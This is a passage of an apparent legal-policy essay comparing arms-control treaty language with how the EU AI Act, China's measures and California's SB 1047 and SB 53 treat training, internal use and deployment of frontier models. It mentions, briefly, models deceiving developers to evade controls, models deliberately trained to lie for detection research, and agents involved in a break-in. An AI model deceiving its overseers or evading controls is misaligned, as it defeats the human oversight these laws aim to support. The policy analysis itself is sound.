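The broad reading depended on Article II, which defined an ABM system as one to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this list was part of the definition, so the ban in Article V did not apply to a laser in space, which was not on the list. In his view, only a separate clause, Agreed Statement D, dealt with new technology, and it restricted only deployment.

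Harbour finds this unconvincing. The word "currently" would be pointless if the list were permanent, and Agreed Statement D itself refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", so an ABM system could evidently use new kinds of components. Most of the negotiating record also supports the strict reading. In September 1971 the Americans wanted Article V to mention new devices explicitly, but they dropped the phrase after Viktor Karpov, the Soviet negotiator, assured them that his wording covered "any type of present or future components". She concedes that the record also contains the best evidence for Sofaer, because the Soviet draft of Article II at that time defined systems by their components, and Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Even so, the strict reading is much better supported, and Congress enforced it in practice by refusing to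 fund tests that violated it.

Supporters of the broad reading also had a political argument. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which presents a study by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, claims that the strict reading would make the missile shield an "endless, wasteful research program". The argument has some merit, because a government that pays for research year after year will come under pressure to use the results, as would a company allowed to train models it could never sell. But the drafters accepted this drawback deliberately, because a tested system in space would have brought a nationwide defence much closer.

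Not everyone accepted Smith's starting point. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* contrasts his view, which allows development up to field testing, with looser testimony that seemed to allow it up to deployment. Another paper from the same conservative think tank, *Weighing the Evidence*, counts work on prototypes as permitted research. The Pentagon flew an infrared sensor on a Boeing 767, and the sensor would have been illegal if it counted as an air-based component. But the Pentagon called the project the Airborne Optical Adjunct, and the treaty allowed adjuncts that could not replace a radar.

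The dispute is a good reason to define an AI model by what it can do, and to put any promise about future technology in the text instead of leaving it in the minutes. If a statute covered only models "currently" built in a certain way, a company that built one differently could make the same argument. The treaty lasted until 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates President George W. Bush's formal notice of withdrawal to 13 December 2001.

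### A ban on design work

The Iran nuclear deal restricted earlier stages of weapons work than any of these treaties. Iran concluded it with six other governments and the European Union in July 2015, and the UN Security Council endorsed it that month in *Resolution 2231*. In Section T of the deal's first annex, Iran promised not to do four kinds of work that could help someone develop a nuclear explosive. One is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others involve systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, high-speed cameras and similar instruments for studying explosions, and neutron sources set off by explosives. Iran could ask a joint commission to approve monitored non-nuclear work with the detonation systems and the instruments, but the ban on simulations had no such exception.

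Section T is the closest thing in weapons law to a ban on a computation. It also removes much of the vagueness that Foster left, because a physicist who simulates a bomb has broken the rule whatever his reasons. Its weakness is that violations are hard to detect. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* warns that cover stories easily disguise computer modelling. The institute is a Washington group that has long been critical of Iran's nuclear programme, but the technical point doesn't depend on its politics, since a simulation can run on an ordinary computer in an ordinary office.

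Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so a ban on it would be easier to verify than Section T of the Iran nuclear deal. But light retraining of an existing model, like the kind that produced Dolphin, would be as hard for an inspector to detect as a bomb simulation. The Iran deal also wasn't durable, since the United States left in 2018 and UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

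### Development, production and use in export law

Unlike most of these treaties, American export controls define each stage in writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, defines "development" as related to all stages before serial production, including design, prototypes and pilot production. "Production" means all production stages, such as manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The bureau has long read this last list as cumulative, so instructions covering only operation do not meet the definition.

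These definitions have a narrower purpose than the treaty terms. They identify which information needs a licence before it goes abroad, and they don't forbid any development at home. An entry on the control list might cover technology for the "development" or "production" of a certain engine but not for its use. The line between development and production can be a little imprecise, because a mistake usually just leads to a licence application. Both definitions include testing, but the one for development specifies the testing of prototypes.

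An AI law could usefully borrow an export-control rule for products that change after they reach the market. Under a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "specially designed", a product stays in production while its maker improves its reliability or adds minor features, but a new version that changes its basic performance or capability returns to development until it enters production itself. If an AI law treated updates the same way, a company that corrected a model's tone would have no new duties, while one that taught the model to find software flaws would be developing again, even if millions of people were already using the older version.

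The Bureau of Industry and Security applied export controls directly to weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence, with some exceptions, to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. The bureau reasoned that the weights are the valuable part because a model's design is often public or easy to reverse-engineer. It classified them under code 4E091, which belongs to the group for technology, such as blueprints and manuals, rather than the group for software.

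The firm with the unsold model could have trained it in the United States and used it there without a licence, but might have needed one to store a copy in a foreign data centre. The rule did not cover published weights, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used "develop" and "produce" loosely here, though it defines them carefully elsewhere, saying that companies use computing power both to "develop" and to "produce" their largest models.

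Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the control, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody learned how well it worked. Export law applied to frontier AI again in June 2026, with the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable.

### Whether AI has a production stage

For most weapons, development and production differ in cost, scale and visibility. Engineers develop a missile once, and a factory then makes hundreds, each needing metal, fuel and workers. A government that learns of the prototype still has time to stop production. With AI, development accounts for nearly all the expense.

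Training a model takes far more resources than copying it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training the unsold model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would then take about 83 million chip-hours and cost around $170 million. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under half an hour.

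Copying a model's weights matters to the law mainly when the new copy leaves the developer's control, and "transfer" or "release" describes that better than "production". A drafter could call any copying "production", since it turns one object into two. But companies routinely copy weights to make backups and to load them onto more servers, so a ban on producing a model would apply almost as soon as training ended.

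Running many copies, or instances, is more like running a factory. Each instance uses chips and electricity, and more instances do more work. If 20,000 chips trained the unsold model, the run took just under six months. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of one), which takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. Suppose also that each chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second for this work. The same 20,000 chips can then generate 10 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. The firm owns this capacity on the day training ends. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky similarly estimated that the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

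The economic equivalent of mass production is running the model, which export law would classify as operation, and therefore as "use". A statute that banned production but allowed internal use could ban and allow the same act. Export law also defines development as everything before serial production, and a company trains only one model of each version, so its lawyers could argue that the model never leaves development and the production ban never applies.

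The chemical and nuclear definitions fit AI better because they don't depend on a factory. Making one gram of sarin is production, and building one prototype bomb is manufacture. By the same logic, a company produces a dangerous model when training first gives the weights the dangerous ability. But this makes production the last moment of development, so a law could not allow all of development and forbid production. A drafter would do better to leave out "production" and name the acts that can be separated: training a model, running it, giving outsiders access and handing over the weights.

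### Arguments over the comparison with weapons

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues for learning from the older agreements. He focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, because chips, like uranium, are physical things that inspectors can count. He thinks that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement would be about as hard as the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation is substantial and includes ways to inspect hardware without exposing the owner's secrets.

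Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) are more doubtful in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which deals mainly with military systems. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, so banning all military AI would be about as impractical as banning all military uses of electricity. Inspections also reveal less about software, because a government can change what a system does after the inspectors leave. The owners of a chemical plant can change what it makes too, but they have to alter tanks and pipes to do it.

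In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the aim of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They consider it impractical because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and dangerous because a society that relies on such AI being scarce will be badly prepared when it no longer is. They would rather put the effort into defences that work even if bad actors have the technology.

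Baker's argument and theirs conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different times. The first developer to reach a new capability needs many chips, which inspectors can look for. Once other developers can get the same capability from a modest number of chips, or from published weights, inspectors have much less to look for. A rule on development modelled on weapons treaties can therefore delay the spread of a capability for some time, but the materials needed for that capability, unlike enriched uranium, become easier to obtain every year.

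## When an unreleased model is covered by the EU AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act start at one of two events taken from product law, placing on the market or putting into service, rather than at production. Neither obviously covers a company that keeps its best model to itself. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from the Hugging Face break-in, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. She warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. Pistillo, whose chapter goes through the text article by article, called the question open in May 2026. The answer differs for a model and for the system around it.

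### The events that trigger the Act

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. Under the definition in Article 3(3), a developer can likewise become a provider by putting a system into service, but not by putting a model into service.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate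 language, or images or video from text. Training the unsold model took 1,200 times that much compute.

Under Article 3(9), a provider places a system or model on the market when it first makes it available. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model for use or distribution on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for the purpose its provider intends.

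Because Article 3(11) includes the words "own use", a company can put an AI system into service without supplying it to anyone else. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it to decide who gets a loan has put that system into service, even if it never sells it. An AI developer that gives its engineers a coding assistant is in much the same position.

Coverage by the Act gives a regulator limited power, because the Act imposes few duties on most systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in a minimal-risk tier. An ordinary coding assistant probably belongs there, but one that assigned work to engineers or rated them could count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes worker management. The heavy duties for high-risk systems on that list start only in December 2027.

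The duties on models matter more here. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. A regulator would want these duties to apply to an unreleased model, but they depend on the model being placed on the market, which is the hardest trigger to apply to internal use.

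### Pistillo's routes to internal use

Pistillo's strongest argument about systems is the one based on own use, because it needs little beyond the definitions. The definition of an AI system does not restrict who may give it inputs or use its outputs, and Article 2 has no general exclusion for internal use. The provider can be based anywhere. It is unclear how a court would read "in the Union" when the servers are in one country and the user is in another. The Commission's general guide to product rules helps a little, since it treats a product as put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union. On that view, an engineer in Munich who logs in to a server in Virginia is using the system in the Union.

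Pistillo also argues that a provider or its staff could be a deployer under Article 2(1)(b), which applies to deployers established or located in the Union. This argument is sound for the company but doubtful for an individual engineer, because Article 3(4) requires a deployer to use the system under its own authority, and the engineer works under the employer's. Deployer status also adds little in practice, because most deployer duties concern high-risk systems.

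Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses the system's output in the Union. Recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so code or a research memo would qualify. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators included this rule at least partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. But the wording is much broader and, read literally, could apply to an American provider because somebody in Europe shared a picture its system had made.

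None of these arguments applies directly to a model. Pistillo first tries to cover models through a broad reading of "placing on the market". Article 3(10) doesn't require a sale, and the EU's deforestation regulation, which uses the same phrase about commercial activity, includes use in the trader's own business. On this reading, a company that gives its European staff a model for their work has placed it on the market. Pistillo rightly doubts this reading. It strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, although the drafters used both terms and applied only the first to models.

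His better argument about models comes from Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market, as if the provider had sold it. This applies even when the company puts the system into service for its own use. Companies almost always build a model into a system before using it internally, because a bare model can't read the company's code or start an experiment until somebody gives it tools and permissions.

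In support, Pistillo argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate weaker internal tools and leave the most capable ones unregulated. That would be a strange result, but the argument does not establish his conclusion. A court could avoid the result by applying the rules for systems to all internal tools, including the most capable, and still hold that the extra rules for models start at an actual release.

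### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the best counterargument, which is that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company that relies on another sentence of the recital has to accept this one too, and "in any case" suggests that the exclusion takes priority. Pistillo quotes the exclusion only in a footnote and does not weigh it against his argument.

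The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways to place a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include offering the model through an API, a cloud service, a public repository or a chatbot. The list also includes using the model in an internal process, if the company could not supply its customers without that process or if the process affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission based this last item on the exclusion for internal use, which covers only processes that meet neither condition.

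Pistillo cites this example in favour of the broad reading of "placing on the market", but he quotes only the words about internal processes and leaves out the conditions. The complete example supports a narrower reading, in which some internal use of a model counts, depending on its purpose.

Most disputes will be over the word "essential". It describes the process, not the model, so a company that sells software can hardly say that writing it is inessential, even if its engineers wrote software before they had the model. A model that drafts minutes of internal meetings would probably not be covered. Research on a successor model is harder to classify, because the company does not yet have a product for the research to be essential to. The condition about rights is easier to meet. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that uses a powerful internal system to study its users' behaviour,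 including their emotional responses and social connections, which would affect their rights to privacy and data protection.

Neither condition depends on how dangerous the model is. A company could use a model to search for flaws in widely used software without supplying a product or affecting anyone's rights. The next sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo doesn't discuss, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. This makes more sense as a limit on the exclusion immediately before it. On that reading, a frontier developer cannot rely on the exclusion for purely internal processes, although a company with a smaller model can. The word "relevant" can also be read as referring back to the ordinary rules, but then the sentence would add nothing.

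All of this rests on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Pistillo himself applies that rule to Recital 109, which appears to exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research, a broader exemption than the articles give. A developer's lawyers could use the same rule against him, arguing that Article 2(1)(a) requires a model to be on the market and that a recital cannot waive that requirement. The reply is that Article 3(10) mentions "use" as well as distribution and doesn't require payment, so the recital helps interpret a flexible definition. That reply is probably good enough, but it depends on the broad reading, which Pistillo considered the weaker of his two arguments about models.

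The Commission's guidelines don't settle the matter either, because they aren't binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. This matters more now that the Commission can evaluate models before release, a power it has had since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

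### Exemptions for research and testing

Three separate provisions of the Act protect research. Article 2(6) permanently exempts a system or model that its maker specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model, but only until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while their makers use them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

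Article 2(6) is narrow because a model must be both developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that trains a general model and then assigns it to research does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain under the Act even when people use them for research. It also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only temporarily, under Article 2(8).

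The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently or to patch weaknesses in current products would be product-oriented.

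The purpose test is useful, but scale is a poor guide to whether a project is scientific research, as Pistillo partly concedes. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly scientific. The GDPR's preamble sets no size limit on scientific research and includes applied and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, accepts that the Commission might decide to count projects as large as the collider as scientific research.

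The words "AI systems or AI models" in Article 2(6) leave one case unclear. A company might build a research system with a single scientific purpose around a general model that it also uses for many other things. Pistillo suggests that the "or" could exempt whichever of the two meets the test by itself, in this case the system, but he leaves the point open. That reading fits the purpose of the rule because it keeps the model under the Act. The model has the dangerous ability, and the company can quickly put it in another system.

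Article 2(8) is broader than Article 2(6) while it lasts. It could exempt all of pre-training, post-training and evaluation, although Pistillo notes that its exact scope is unsettled. He does not mention that its final sentence excludes testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) describes as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Gerard Smith drew a similar line for mobile missile defences in 1972. A firm may therefore gain nothing by calling its engineers' daily work "evaluation", because they are working on real code.

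Article 3(63) excludes a model only while it is used for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market. A company that never sells its model could claim that all its use comes "before" that point, but it would still need to be using the model for one of those three purposes, and maintaining the payroll software is none of them. Recital 97 narrows the exclusion further by requiring that research and development be the sole purpose, although the word "sole" does not appear in the article. If building the model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends on the day the company does so.

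### Duties before release for a model the Act covers anyway

A company that plans to sell a model in the EU needs to know how early its duties begin. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development as well as from its sale or use. According to Freshfields, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the first large pre-training run. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that development before and after the model reaches the market is part of the same lifecycle.

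The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds detail to the Act, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. Measure 4.2 allows them to continue with a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest EU law comes to a rule that can stop a training run, although the company itself judges what is acceptable.

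Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe in a Model Report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 adds a high-level account of how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code was plainly written with models that help build their successors in mind. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk also includes the ability to automate AI research.

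The timing weakens these measures. Kwon and Casper point out that a detailed Model Report is due only when a company places the model on the market. Until then, the main document about internal systems is the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in broad terms. Companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so a regulator could learn about a break-in before it learned much about the model that caused it.

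If internal deployment can count as placing a model on the market, the Model Report is due sooner. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the system card came out. If staff in Europe had access from the first day, the report was arguably due then under Recital 97, while Anthropic was still learning what the model could do. If the recital doesn't cover internal use, the relevant date was when Anthropic first supplied the model to an outside customer in the EU.

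Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Mythos as a model that needs to comply, and describes its restricted release to vetted partners as the sort of staged access that the guidance on systemic risk recommends. This fits the definition in Article 3(10), which sets no minimum number of customers, so one partner in the EU with commercial access should be enough to meet it.

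The lifecycle duties also seem to conflict with Article 2(8), which exempts development before release. The two are consistent if the duties apply only to providers and a company becomes a provider only when it releases a model. It must then be able to show that it also managed the risks during training, so a company that seriously plans to sell a model has to start early. A company that abandons its plans never has to show this. The result is perverse when a developer finds a model too dangerous to sell, because keeping it in-house would end the Article 55 duties unless internal deployment also counts as release.

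### An internal agent, a safety experiment and an office in Dublin

If a company in Paris builds its newest model into a coding agent that can read and change the company's code, the agent is an AI system, and the company puts it into service when the first of its own engineers starts using it. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market unless the exclusion for purely internal processes applies. That exclusion probably doesn't apply if the engineers work on software that customers use, and the recital's sentence on systemic risk makes it harder to apply to a frontier model. PPC Land reports that the Commission applies the duties for both models and systems when a provider makes a system built on its own model available on the market. Recital 97 has the same rule for a system the provider puts into service.

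The engineers may start using the agent while the model is still in training, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6. If the Commission is right that a model's whole development is one lifecycle, the company can hardly treat each new snapshot as a new model with a new exemption. Any training after the engineers start using one snapshot would then come after the model's first use. Companies will object that an early trial by a few engineers would end the exemption for the whole project. The Act sets no threshold for how much use is enough.

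Now suppose the same company trains a small model to lie under certain conditions so that its researchers can study how to detect lying, and uses it for nothing else. This is the clearest case for the Article 2(6) exemption, even though the model is misaligned by design. The exemption becomes doubtful if the company adapts the results to improve the safety training of its next product, since the research then has a commercial use. A sensible court would look at why the company built the model, not at what the company later learned from it, because almost any finding can be useful to somebody.

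The researchers could also lose the exemption by publishing their small model. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the drafters did not account for the practice of publishing models and code alongside scientific papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, so academics who do this may have duties under the Act. Pistillo cites an argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a system released to the public no longer has research as its sole purpose. Treating released models differently is defensible because anyone can obtain a model once its weights are public, but it discourages researchers from letting others check their results.

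A "helpful only" version of a commercial model would not qualify under Article 2(6), because a company that makes one to test a product is doing product-oriented work. The company has to rely on Article 2(8) instead, for as long as that exemption lasts.

The third company runs its model in California, where its staff use it to write a research memo. They send the memo to colleagues in Dublin, who act on it. Article 2(1)(c) applies because the model's output is used in the Union. The company is a deployer in a third country, so the article covers it whether or not it is also a provider. According to the Commission's transparency guidelines, quoted by Slaughter and May, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not trigger duties by itself, but the company sent this memo on purpose.

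Article 2(1)(c) concerns AI systems, however, and the company has not put this one into service in the Union, nor has anyone in Dublin used it. Recital 97 therefore does not apply, and the duties for models would apply only if the Commission could show that the work in California was essential to a service in the EU or affected people's rights there. Otherwise, the company would have only the light duties for an ordinary system and none of those in Article 55.

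If the staff in Dublin log in to the model themselves, they are using the system in the Union, and the argument from own use and Recital 97 applies in full. The case for coverage may be stronger if they work for an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the American parent has arguably supplied the system to a deployer, and the argument no longer depends on the words "own use". The law therefore treats an engineer in Dublin who types the question herself differently from one whose colleague in California types it for her, although the risk to anyone outside the company is about the same.

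### The unsold model under the Act

The Act does not apply to the unsold model, however dangerous it is, if everyone who uses the model or its output is outside the EU. If even a few of the firm's engineers in a European office have used it for coding, the system has been in service since they first used it, and the model is probably covered as well. A court could decide that the model is not covered, because the legal force of Recital 97 and the meaning of "essential" are open to dispute, but the Commission's guidelines point towards coverage.

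The research exemptions would not keep the firm outside the Act. The firm used the model for ordinary coding as well as research, so scientific research was not its sole purpose, as Article 2(6) requires. The Article 2(8) exemption covered the training run and early tests, but ended when the engineers began to rely on the model. Giving one outside evaluator access does not by itself affect whether the Act applies, because handing over a model for testing is not supplying it for distribution or commercial use.

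The unsold model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the firm would have to meet the duties in Article 55 even though it never offered the model to anyone. It could avoid most of them by blocking access from its European offices. This would be easy for a firm with a handful of engineers in Europe, but it would not make the model any safer.

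### China's exemption for development and use

China addressed the same question in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public. Because the exemption covers use as well as development, an internal coding agent is clearly outside the Measures, whether or not the engineers are doing research.

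Once a company offers a service, some of its duties also cover training. Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources in pre-training and later training. Article 55 of the EU Act similarly covers development once a model is on the market. The Chinese drafters were mainly concerned with what the public would read and see, and a model the public never uses does not raise that concern. If the firm with the unsold model were in Shanghai, the Measures would impose no duties on it during the five months, even if the model could break into a power company's network.

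## How American laws define deployment and internal use

American legislators have mostly written their own definitions of deployment, whereas the EU took its triggers from product law. In 2024 they treated serious internal use much like a release. The state laws they have since enacted use "deploy" only for giving outsiders access and set separate, lighter duties for internal use.

### Training and use in SB 1047

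California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed one set of duties on developers before they began training a model and another before they put it into use. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect the project against theft and misuse, build the means for a full shutdown and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, including how they would address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. The bill came closest to regulating the creation of a capability by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

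The later duties applied before the developer used the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it, or offered it to the public. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could continue training and testing the model but could not release it or use it for other purposes.

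SB 1047 permitted development and forbade deployment, including internal deployment. Its exception covered only uses "exclusively" related to training or evaluating the model. An engineer who fixed a bug with a new snapshot would have fallen outside the exception even if she also learned something about the snapshot, because fixing the bug was a second purpose. Research on a successor was also outside the exception, because the training or evaluation had to be of the same model. A company could still have argued about what is "related to" evaluation, but it would have had less room to do so than under most later laws.

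The unsold model exceeds the bill's computation and cost thresholds, so the bill would have covered it. The firm would have had duties before training began and more before its engineers used the model for coding. It could have used the model for those five months only if its safeguards had reduced the risk of a serious cyberattack to a reasonable level. Giving the outside evaluator access would not have changed these requirements.

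Some provisions were written mainly with products in mind. A developer had to keep its test records for as long as the model was in commercial or public use, plus five years. That period never starts for a model that nobody outside the company uses, so it is unclear how long the developer would have had to keep those records.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a company deployed a system in a high-risk setting. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report shaped California's next attempt at legislation.

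### Third parties and internal use in SB 53

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law firm ZwillGen lists safety procedures before training and the shutdown capability among the requirements that SB 53 left out. SB 53 also has no general ban on using or releasing a dangerous model. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

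Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition covers both selling access and publishing weights, although the two have very different consequences. Making the model available to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than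 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Under the exception for evaluation, giving an unsold model to an evaluator does not count as deployment, a case that Meta's definition of internal deployment left in doubt. The exception would not cover partners like those that got Claude Mythos Preview, because they were using the model to find flaws in their own software. Customers who try a model a few days before its launch are harder to classify, since they are testing the model but also starting to build on it. The law also does not define "third party". It counts affiliates' revenue in determining whether a developer is large, but leaves unclear whether a developer that gives its model to a sister company has deployed it.

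The duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

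Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public, but legislators removed that provision, according to a California Legislature analysis.

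Some duties under California's SB 53 apply before deployment. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and from then on it must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as focusing on "deployment-stage obligations", which is true of the transparency report but not of these earlier duties.

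However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it injures or kills somebody or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face break-in did not physically hurt anybody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company in that way.

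A company whose internal review goes badly can still use the model unless its own framework forbids it, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it would have to explain publicly why it weakened its promises just after a bad review.

### What counts as extensive use

SB 53 does not define "extensively", a word that appears only in the part about reviewing a model. The rest of the framework and the confidential summaries cover internal use of any extent. A company that gives a new model to five engineers must therefore still manage the risks, but it may not have to review the model before they start. Kwon and Casper call the missing definition a critical ambiguity, but they go a little too far in treating the word as the threshold at which duties on internal use begin.

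If extensive use were measured by its duration, login records would make it easy to check, but only afterwards. The unsold model would meet any plausible test, since staff used it for five months. The review, however, is supposed to be part of the decision to use the model extensively, when nobody yet knows how long the use will last. A court could ask how long the company planned to use the model, but the company would then have good reason to describe the first month of any use as a trial.

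Volume is also easy to measure, at least for the company. Suppose use counted as extensive once the computation spent running a model reached 1% of the computation spent training it. For the unsold model, that is 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 6 trillion tokens at the earlier assumption of 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, 1,000 engineers would each have to keep about 28 agents busy for eight hours a day over 150 days to reach that total. But 1,000 such agents attacking other companies' networks around the clock for three days would use only about 0.002% of the training computation. Routine office work would therefore reach the threshold long before a short, dangerous experiment did.

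Reliance is probably the best of the three readings. Under it, use is extensive if the company's work would suffer noticeably when it switched the model off. This fits the purpose of a review, because a company that depends on a model will hesitate to withdraw it after a warning sign, so the review should happen before the dependence develops. But reliance grows gradually. Engineers try a tool, a few teams adopt it, and months later staff no longer remember how to do the job without it, so there is no clear date on which a review falls due.

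None of these readings covers a model that a company uses very little but gives dangerous permissions. A single "helpful only" agent that can start training runs may be riskier than a thousand ordinary coding assistants, but nobody would naturally call its use extensive. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a system does, such as having access to sensitive infrastructure or working with weaker safeguards. They also mention a cap on the total computation used to run a model, which is harder to evade but may not reflect the risk. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a review as soon as a model gets certain permissions or reaches the cap.

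For now, companies largely decide for themselves what "extensively" means, because they write the frameworks that describe their own practices. If a company writes that it reviews every model before more than 50 employees can use it, it has set its own threshold and has to keep to it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before giving staff access would satisfy almost any reading of the word.

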